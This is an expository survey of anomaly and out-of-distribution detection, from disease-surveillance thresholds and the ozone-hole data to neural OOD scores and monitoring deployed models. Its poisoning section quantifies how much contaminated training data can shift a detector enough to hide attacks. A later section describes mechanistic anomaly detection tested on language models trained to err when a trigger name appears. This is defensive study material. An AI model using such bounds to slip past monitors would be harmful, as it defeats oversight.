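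This happens at any rate of growth. Once cases have risen by a steady $d$ a day through all seven baseline days, the baseline's standard deviation is $2.16d$. With the gap, the test day is $6d$ above the baseline mean, or 2.8 standard deviations. Without the gap, it is $4d$ above, or 1.9. Neither reaches the threshold of three, so health officials have to act on the early alarms and shouldn't assume the outbreak is over when the alarms stop.

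The short baseline also causes false alarms, because seven days give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, C2 raises a false alarm about once every 65 days, compared with once every 740 if the true mean and standard deviation were known. An agency that monitors 100 clinics would get one or two false alarms a day. Even with a clean baseline, C2 detects a one-day excess of three standard deviations only slightly more than half the time.

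The method that Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 for England and Wales uses a longer history, comparing the current week with the same week in each of the previous five years and the three weeks either side of it, which gives 35 reference weeks. An old outbreak among these weeks would raise the limit, so the method fits its model twice. If a week was $s$ standard deviations above the first fit, and $s$ is more than one, its weight in the second fit is proportional to $1/s^2$. A week at four standard deviations therefore counts a sixteenth as much as an ordinary one.

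However, about 16 per cent of ordinary weeks are more than one standard deviation above average, and reducing their weight makes normal variation look smaller than it is. For bell-shaped counts and a large reference set, the estimated mean is 0.14 standard deviations too low and the estimated standard deviation is 11 per cent too small. A limit meant to give false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks then gives them in 2.6 per cent.

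Angela Noufaily and colleagues revised the method in 2013. They reduced the weight only of weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above the expected count, which brings the false alarm rate in the same calculation down to 1.1 per cent. They also left the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline, so that a slowly building outbreak can't raise its own limit for half a year. But when a laboratory introduces a more sensitive test and permanently finds more cases, the model also takes half a year to begin adjusting to the new level.

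### Learning only from accepted data

Excluding every observation that raised an alarm protects the expectation from brief faults but, as with moving thresholds, can leave the detector stuck with an outdated expectation. After the harmless jump of 60, the sensor with a threshold of 30 would accept only one new reading in 740. It would raise an alarm nearly every day, and its expectation would not begin to update for two years, on average. Without the exclusion, the alarms would mostly stop after two weeks.

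The excluded data are still useful if someone looks at them, because a sudden increase in their number suggests that the source, the instrument or the definition of normal has changed. People then have to find out which.

### The ozone hole over Antarctica

A well-known story about excluded data concerns the ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large decline in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica for years. According to the story, NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared.

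Bhartia and McPeters (2018) dispute this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, writing that the software did reject the data. Both are NASA scientists, and Bhartia was the lead author of NASA's first presentation on the hole. The software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone is distributed by altitude, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged values far outside that range because it couldn't process them reliably. When NASA processed the data for September and October 1983, the software flagged a large amount of data over Antarctica.

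But staff noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days, according to Bhartia and McPeters. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime, and soon ruled that out. Then they compared its data with readings from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings looked normal, at about twice the satellite values, but they were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake. The Halley Bay data would have helped, but the British group hadn't sent them to the international archive.

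Correct readings from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the satellite data. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper, and showed the first satellite map of the hole in August 1985.

This is the participants' own account, published more than 30 years later. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, also concludes that NASA noticed and investigated the increase in flagged data, but it relies on statements by the same two men. The blog dates the start of processing to August 1984, while Bhartia and McPeters give June. The abstract is the best evidence against the popular story, because the team wrote it in December 1984 and so couldn't have learned of the low values from the British paper.

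So the exclusion rule didn't prevent the discovery, although it made the data harder to use until the team extended the profiles to lower values. The faulty reference readings, which served as the independent check, caused more of the delay. A detector's designer might easily have assumed those readings were correct.

The slow decline was also hard to see in single readings. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British authors, wrote to a NASA centre about values of around 200 Dobson units and asked whether satellites could confirm them. NASA had no processed data for that season yet. Bhartia and McPeters point out that satellites had occasionally recorded 200 units over Antarctica since 1970, so such a value was not surprising by itself. The surprising decline over the years became clear from a long record at one station.

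### Deliberate contamination

Some slow changes are deliberate. A person who can add data to a detector's training set may try to move the expectation until something harmful looks normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how far an attacker can move the expectation of a simple detector, which averages its training data to find a centre and raises an alarm for anything farther from the centre than a radius $r$.

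Let $D$ be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, after the detector has learned from $i$ contaminated points. If it began with $n$ points and never forgets any, then

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If it keeps a fixed number $n$ of points and makes room by forgetting, the worst case is

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19,000 contaminated points with unlimited memory but only 3,000 with the fixed window. Unlimited memory is safer because each new point counts for less than the one before, but this also makes the detector gradually less able to follow legitimate changes.

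These formulas assume that all the new data are contaminated. If only a share $\nu$ is, the legitimate points pull the centre back. Each contaminated point moves it outwards by at most $1/n$ of a radius, and each legitimate point moves it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1 - \nu)D$, so the expected displacement is at most

$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

Contaminating 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, however long the contamination continues, but a shift of about that size may be enough to hide an attack. When Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests, the 20 types of attack they examined were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. By their formula, contaminating between 5.5 and 15 per cent of the data would have hidden them. For one attack, the predicted threshold was 15.2 per cent. In a simulation,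 that attack failed at 14 per cent contamination and succeeded at 16 per cent, so the bound was accurate in that case.

The bound requires the detector to keep learning from all the legitimate data. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, and they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose to monitor the false alarm rate. When it exceeds a cap $\alpha$, the operator stops the updates and reloads an earlier, safe version of the model. The expected displacement is then at most

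$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1 - \nu)}{(1 - \nu)(1 - \alpha)}$$

For a 5 per cent share and a cap of 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. They suggest holding back new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, to make the estimate of the false alarm rate reliable.

The defence has the same weakness as excluding flagged data. A harmless change in the traffic also raises the false alarm rate, and reloading the old model then restores an outdated expectation. The bounds don't cover this case, because they assume the legitimate data keep their original average.

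Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied an anomaly detector for backbone networks, the main links between large parts of the internet. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and treats traffic that doesn't fit them as a possible anomaly. Contaminating the training data substantially improved an attacker's chance of escaping detection. Their defence replaces variance with a robust measure of spread based on medians. When trained on contaminated data, the robust detector was harder to evade and raised fewer false alarms than the original.

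Medians help here, as they do in the median-based threshold, because contamination moves them only slightly. If 10 per cent of a bell-shaped dataset is contaminated, its median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme the contaminated values are. For three other common methods, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of contaminated samples needed to hide an attack, and checks the estimates on standard test data. Such estimates can show operators how vulnerable a detector is before they use it.

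Robust statistics protect against a minority of contaminated readings. They don't help when a machine slowly wears out, because the wear affects all the new readings and the median rises along with the mean.

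## Judging single inputs with neural networks

Engineers train many neural networks once and then freeze them, so slow changes in the inputs can't shift what the networks treat as normal. They then attach a detector that judges each input by itself. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks receives a picture of a dog. Every label it can give is wrong, so the detector should raise an alarm. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

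An OOD detector judges each input without using earlier ones, so the order of the inputs doesn't affect its verdicts. A stream monitor can add up a hundred readings of 104 and find the cracked bearing, but an OOD detector would miss it. Because the detector's expectation is fixed after training, an attacker can't shift it by sending contaminated inputs later, but a harmless new kind of input will also keep raising alarms until someone retrains the model.

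The threshold is usually a fixed percentile of the scores on normal inputs that the engineers held back from training.

### Four scores from one classifier

A classifier works in two steps. Its earlier layers turn the image $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $e(x)$. The last layer turns the features into one number per category, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

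$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest surprise score uses only the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$1 - \max_k p_k$$

The maximum softmax probability is the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely category, so a low value means that no category clearly stands out. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it for finding both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs, and warned that the probability, viewed in isolation, is a misleading measure of confidence.

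Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (12, 4, 3) and (7, −1, −2) both give a top probability of 0.9995, although the second set is five lower throughout. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps this information with the score

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

which is −12 for the first set and −7 for the second. A higher energy means less total evidence for the known categories. In the paper's own example, a normal image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. One weakness, according to *TriScore* (2026), is that a network may give some categories higher logits on every input. Energy then depends partly on which category the input resembles, so *TriScore* subtracts each category's average logit first.

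The other two scores use the features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the nearest category's average:

$$\min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary around those averages. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has 5, and they are uncorrelated. An input that differs from the average by 3 on only the first feature scores 9, while one that differs by 5 on only the second scores 1. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates this distance at several layers of the network and combines the results.

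Mahalanobis distance treats each category as a single bell-shaped cloud. If the trucks form two separate clumps, one for front views and one for side views, their average is in the empty space between, and an input there gets the lowest possible score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the $k$th nearest training image:

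$$\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{e(x)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert}$$

The division gives every feature vector a length of one, so the score depends only on their directions. An input between the two clumps is now far from all the training images and scores high.

### Results on near and far data

How well a method detects OOD data depends heavily on how much that data differs from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on "near" and "far" OOD data. One set of classifiers was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as airplanes and cats. For these classifiers, the near data were photographs of other objects, and the far data were digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Another classifier was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives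 the AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Far data are easier than near data to detect with every score, but on ImageNet this is partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets used with it into near and far by how well the detectors did on them.

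No method was best on every dataset. With ImageNet, ASH, which prunes and rescales the features before the last layer, reached 0.78 on near data and 0.96 on far data, the best results among methods that don't change the classifier's training. With CIFAR-10 it reached only 0.75 and 0.78, well below MSP. Another test counted blurred and stylised pictures of known categories as normal, and no method performed well on it. Such pictures are new but harmless, so a detector that does well on the standard test may still raise many unnecessary alarms.

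Researchers later studied what determines which score performs best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four image collections. They sorted the out-of-distribution data into near, mid and far by measured distances, and used rank tests to find groups of scores that were statistically tied for best.

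| OOD data | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest logit | No clear winner |
| Mid | Distance to category averages or decision boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far | Distance to category averages, decision boundaries or neighbours | Parts of the features outside the main training directions |

The convolutional networks learned from scratch, while the transformers started from pretrained weights, so comparing the two columns can't separate the effect of the network's design from that of pretraining.

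Training also matters when the design is fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training recipes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no detector was best for all 56 classifiers. A small change to a detector can also make a large difference. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 6 per cent of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's cases, while a version that first normalises the features was best in 34 per cent.

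Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new classifier without using any OOD data. They used eight measurements of the classifier's features, such as how tightly each category clusters around its average. Their predictor, trained on one type of convolutional network, shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for another type. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the overall best was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for any single fixed score.

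That comparison overstates the predictor's benefit because the best score on the shortlist is chosen with hindsight. On near data, the average shortfall was 2.08 for the best fixed score, 0.93 for the predicted shortlist and 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size. Random choice therefore accounts for more than half the gain on near data, as it does on mid and far data. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so an operator can't yet rely on the method to choose a detector for a different family of models.

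### Do these scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores can't solve the problem. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the category, and the feature distances measure whether the input produces unusual features, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different source. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane.

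In their clearest experiment, a network classified airplanes, cats and trucks correctly 95 per cent of the time, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error no feature-based detector could avoid. For several ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, although a real detector wouldn't have the OOD images for training. Even this classifier made errors on the harder data. With the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. A detector that draws curved boundaries might do better on the same features, so calling this error irreducible, as Li and colleagues do, is too strong.

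Features that didn't help with detection were a second source of error. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to select the most useful directions, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't choose the best directions in advance.

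The experiments on uncertainty found both false alarms and missed anomalies. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, which makes the classifier uncertain even though the picture is normal. The AUROC for telling these pictures from OOD images was only about 0.6. The classifier made the opposite error with pictures of striped textures, often assigning them to a known category with high confidence. With thresholds set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate, MSP missed 66.5 per cent of the OOD images on average across 14 models and three OOD datasets, and the largest model still missed about half.

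The four scores did even worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions, and the scores missed 95 to 96 per cent of them at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, no better than random alarms. For a second dataset, the paper's table lists misses of 83 to 88 per cent, while its text gives more than 92. But the caption pairs pose the same kind of question as the training data, so the model may well answer many of them correctly, in which case missing those would do no harm.

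Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- An extra category for unfamiliar things works if the examples are similar to what arrives later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" category. It recognised bottles and cans as other, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of their datasets. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of known categories, which the classifier ought to handle.
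- Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters worked less well as the training data grew. Like Bayesian surprise, this uncertainty fades as the beliefs settle, although unfamiliar inputs remain possible.

Training on outliers can make a score distinguish them from normal data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when training pushes energy down on normal data and up on outliers, the ideal energy score is equivalent to a classifier that separates the two. This result applies to the outliers used in training, and the keyboard experiment shows that little of the benefit may carry over to others. In the OpenOOD comparison, outlier training achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on near data for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.88 for plain MSP, but the gain for a 200-category version of ImageNet was only from 0.83 to 0.85.

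The argument is right about what the scores measure, but a score can be useful without measuring the source directly. An AUROC of 0.9 on far data means that inputs from a different source often have higher uncertainty and feature distance. However, the experiments show that a low score does not prove that an input is familiar.

### Predicting errors instead of origins

Many operators don't need to know where an input came from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. They call an input outside the model's scope if the model's prediction for it is wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) states that, under this definition, a good monitor accepts correct predictions and rejects wrong ones, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution.

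Suppose a classifier gets 45 of 900 pictures wrong when they resemble its training data. It also gets 40 of 100 pictures of snow-covered trucks wrong, because its training data had none. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags only the 100 truck pictures. It catches 40 of the 85 errors, misses the other 45, and discards 60 correct answers.

This is the best reply to Li and colleagues because uncertainty about the category is relevant when the goal is to predict the classifier's errors. A photograph of several objects isn't OOD, but the classifier may well get it wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores were best at finding misclassified images on both types of network. The best score therefore depends on the goal, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned for OOD detection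 are generally worse at predicting failures. Guérin and colleagues likewise found that comparing monitors on OOD data doesn't identify the best one for errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors.

The reply doesn't justify relying on uncertainty scores when the classifier is confidently wrong. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks. Those answers are errors under either definition, and a monitor based on confidence would accept them. Engineers also need examples of errors to test such a monitor, but the errors in their test data may not resemble those the classifier makes on unfamiliar inputs.

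### The likelihood paradox

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so a detector can use it to calculate each image's surprisal and raise an alarm when it is high. This seems better suited to the original question, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that it can fail badly.

Glow was trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. Glow is a flow, a network that reversibly transforms images into random numbers with a simple distribution, so an image's likelihood can be computed exactly. The table gives the average surprisal in bits per colour value, and each image has 3,072 colour values.

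| Images | Bits per value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| A single uniform colour | 0.59 |

The model had not been trained on house numbers, yet its surprisal was about 1.08 bits per value lower for them than for new photographs, or about 3,300 bits lower over a whole image. A detector that raised an alarm on high surprisal would treat house numbers as more normal than the photographs the model was trained on.

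The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and when a model trained on clothing pictures was given handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't help. In the reverse case, however, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its colour values have roughly the same average but vary less. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data from that curve have an average surprisal of 1.42 nats, while data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 average only 1.04, because they stay closer to the peak. A model trained on the narrower data would assign higher surprisal to the wider data, which fits the asymmetry. As the explanation predicts, making images greyer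 raised their likelihood. The calculation behind this explanation is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, so it doesn't prove that variance is the whole cause in every model.

### Why the densest point almost never occurs

Even a perfect model can have this problem. Take 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in one of the images, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surprisal of a sample $x$ is

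$$\frac{3072}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is its distance from the origin. The origin, where all 3,072 numbers are zero, has the lowest surprisal, 2,823 nats.

But the squares of the numbers average 1, so their sum is close to 3,072 in nearly every sample. The distance from the origin is therefore about $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The chance that a sample lies closer than 50 is less than one in ten trillion. A typical sample has a surprisal of 4,359 nats, so the density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample.

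This happens because density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume available at a given distance from the origin grows with the 3,071st power of that distance. The density falls with distance, but the volume grows faster until the distance reaches about 55, so nearly all the probability is in a thin shell there. A biased coin shows the same effect. If it comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads.

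A uniformly coloured image resembles the origin in this example. It can have a very high density under the model even though the model would almost never generate it.

### Typicality, complexity and ratios

The example suggests a two-sided test, which raises an alarm when surprisal is unusually low or unusually high. Nalisnick and others proposed such a test in 2019 under the name "typicality". For the bell-curve data, surprisal has a mean of 4,359 and a standard deviation of 39. Surprisal at the origin is 39 standard deviations below the mean, so the test flags the origin.

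This depends on which property of the data the test uses. Li and colleagues point out that the average of the 3,072 numbers is also predictably close to zero, and by that measure the origin is typical. The point where every number is 1 is exactly $\sqrt{3072}$ from the origin, so it passes the surprisal test, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. Each test misses one of the two points, and the data don't determine which test to use.

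Two other fixes from 2019 correct for how simple an image is. Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting the image's compressed size from its surprisal, both in bits. Suppose a compression program needs 5 bits per value for a photograph and 3 for a house number (these sizes are invented). With the surprisals from Glow, the photograph scores 3.46 − 5 = −1.54 and the house number scores 2.39 − 3 = −0.61, so the house number now has the higher score.

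Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio between two generative models. One learns from the normal data, and the other learns from corrupted copies, which keep the background but lose much of the meaningful content. If a smooth background makes an image probable under both models, its effect cancels:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{background}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}$$

A likelihood ratio is closer to what the operator wants to know. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is OOD depend on $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{normal})$, and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Surprisal under the correct model of the normal data has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives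 0.92 because its surprisal increases from left to right across the data. It would do very badly if the OOD data were centred on −2 instead. Its advantage depends on information about where the anomalies are, which a better fit to normal data can't supply.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh proved that this problem remains even with a perfect density model. Recording the same data on a different scale changes the density. A change of units only adds a constant to every surprisal, but a nonlinear change of scale can reverse their order and so change which observations look most anomalous.

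Suppose the brightness $x$ of a sensor lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. A reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the dark reading is more surprising. Now record $u = x^4$ instead. The density of $u$ is

$$\frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

which is 0.6 for the bright reading and 50 for the dark one. The bright reading is now the more surprising of the two, although nothing about the sensor has changed. If the detector records $x^2$, the density is the same everywhere and surprisal can't distinguish any readings. Curved scales are common in practice, since image files usually store brightness on one.

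A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. However, it needs a second distribution, and choosing one means assuming what anomalies look like. The typicality test based on surprisal still has the problem because surprisal is calculated from the density.

### A geometric explanation, and later tests

Kamkari and colleagues argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) that a model can give house numbers a high density yet never generate them because it concentrates a small amount of probability in a very thin region. Suppose a model spreads 99.9 per cent of its probability over a square of area 1 and puts the remaining 0.1 per cent in a strip of area 0.00001. The density is about 1 in the square and 100 in the strip, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the strip.

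Simple images occupy thin regions because they can vary in fewer independent ways. Kamkari and colleagues measure this number of ways as local intrinsic dimension, and their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its dimension exceed set thresholds. This clearly outperformed likelihood alone. The dimension estimates are not reliable as absolute numbers, since the method used for diffusion models gives very different values from older methods. Kamkari and colleagues think the detector works anyway because only the ranking of the estimates matters. They also report that a different class of models, energy-based models, gives the best results among likelihood-based detectors, and they leave extending their method to those models for later work.

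The paradox persists in newer generative models. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, after training it on ImageNet. The error it was trained to minimize worked fairly well as a surprise score for photographs of plants and animals but failed completely on textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them. In a separate test with flows trained on faces, a better fit to new faces didn't consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images, and beyond a certain point detection got worse.

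A general limit applies to all these repairs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2021 proof by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath. For almost any single score, there are OOD data whose scores have the same distribution as those of normal data, so a detector using that score can do no better than chance on them. In the bell-curve example, suppose we replace each normal sample with the point $(r, 0, 0, \ldots, 0)$, where $r$ is the sample's distance from the origin. Each new point has one value near 55 and 3,071 zeros, and looks nothing like the original, but has the same surprisal. No one-sided or two-sided threshold on surprisal can separate the new points from the normal samples.

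The proof shows that such data exist, but not that an operator will encounter them. Jaziri and colleagues conclude that a detector should use several measurements. Their detector compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstructions at many noise levels, using both structural and perceptual similarity. They report results as good as or better than those of leading detectors. Using more measurements makes blind spots less likely but can't rule them out, unless the measurements together preserve all the information in the input.

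### Reading a model's internal activations

Where in the network a detector measures also matters. Jaziri and colleagues explain that an attacker can change an image almost invisibly and still cause very different activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute from an input. A few black pixels, by contrast, are obvious in the image but may hardly affect the later layers. Methods based on Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance already use the activations of one or more layers. Other methods use activations to try to determine how the network reached its answer.

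*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes such a monitor for a network that helps an aircraft land by camera. The researchers first identify internal features with a recognisable meaning on which the network's output relies. If those features are absent for a new image, the monitor discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. The paper also calls this detecting inputs outside the model's scope, but Guérin and colleagues define such inputs as those the model gets wrong, whereas the landing monitor checks only whether the features are present. Their presence or absence doesn't establish whether the answer is correct, so engineers still have to measure how many errors the monitor catches.

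Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to cases where the output looks normal. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed it in 2022. Suppose a model predicts that a security camera will show a diamond in a vault. Normally it predicts this because the diamond is there. If a thief has taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the model makes the same correct prediction for a different reason. A mechanistic detector would learn what happens inside the model on trusted cases, and raise an alarm when the model reaches the same answer through a different internal process.

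There is no generally accepted way to measure a network's reason for giving an output, so practical detectors look for unusual activations instead. Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), using language models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Their detector distinguished these cases from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95, which shows that the activations contained a usable signal. But the name appeared in every anomalous question and in no normal one, so the detector could have scored well by reacting to the name rather than to the change in how the model chose its answer.

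Li and colleagues' argument also applies to this ambiguity in the model's activations. A question in an unfamiliar dialect may cause a false alarm by producing unusual activations, even though the model answers it in the usual way. The model may also answer for a new reason while the measured activations barely change, just as the dogs produced activations similar to those of the cats. Success with a planted trigger word is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice an unplanned change in how a model reaches its answers.

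## Telling harmful change from harmless novelty

A model can still answer correctly when its inputs are unfamiliar, and it can start making errors on familiar ones. Suppose a company's spam filter blocks every message that contains a link and accepts the rest. The table gives invented figures for three months.

| Month | Messages with a link | Spam among messages with a link | Spam among messages without one | Filter's accuracy |
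|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| April | 70% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| May | 30% | 20% | 60% | 34% |

In April, the share of messages with a link more than doubles. Any reasonable test on the inputs would raise an alarm, although the filter is as accurate as before. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that their own detector, which tests for differences between distributions, can also react to benign shifts. In May, spammers have stopped using links and staff have begun to share documents by link. The share of messages with a link is back at 30 per cent, but the filter is now wrong about two messages in three.

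A monitor without labels (the correct answers) has only the inputs and what it can calculate from them, such as the filter's verdicts. If it records only whether a message contains a link, its data have the same distribution in March and May, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either month. If its false alarm rate in March is 1 per cent, it has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the collapse in May.

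Recording the words of each message might reveal this change. But whatever inputs are recorded, the correct answers can change while the distribution of those inputs stays the same, so no monitor that sees only unlabelled inputs can catch every harmful shift. Using a larger network or reading the filter's internal activations doesn't remove this limit, because the network's outputs and the activations are both calculated from the same inputs.

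### What assumptions and labels add

Unlabelled data become more useful if the operator can assume that part of the problem has stayed the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not, so the accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. If a filter correctly classifies 95 per cent of messages with a link and 80 per cent of the others, its accuracy rises from 84.5 to 90.5 per cent when the share of messages with a link rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The operator can calculate this without new labels, as long as the old labelled data include every kind of message that now arrives.

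Under label shift, only the frequencies of the outcomes change. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays finds 80 per cent of pneumonia cases (its recall) and correctly clears 95 per cent of other patients (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, the share of X-rays it flags is

$$0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)$$

When the flagged share rises from 8.75 to 20 per cent, $\pi$ must have risen from 5 to 20 per cent. Lipton and colleagues use this kind of calculation to estimate new outcome frequencies from a classifier's predictions alone.

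The spam filter in May satisfies neither assumption. The unlabelled data don't show this, but a few labels would. If someone checks ten randomly chosen messages, a filter with 90 per cent accuracy will have classified five or fewer correctly only about once in 600 tries. In May, the filter would do that badly 92 per cent of the time. Small declines take far more labels to detect.

### Tracking a model's errors

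Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the deployed model's errors directly. They argue that a good warning system should ignore benign shifts and let the operator check it continuously without raising the false alarm rate.

Their measure is the risk, meaning the model's expected loss. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the risk is the error rate. Let $R_0$ be the risk on data like the training data, and $R_i$ the risk at step $i$ after deployment. The operator chooses a tolerable increase $\varepsilon$, and the shift counts as harmful when

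$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i > R_0 + \varepsilon$$

Neither $R_0$ nor the running average is known exactly, so the method calculates an upper bound for $R_0$ from labelled data held back before deployment, and a lower bound for the running average from labels that arrive later. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon$. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so repeated checks don't add false alarms.

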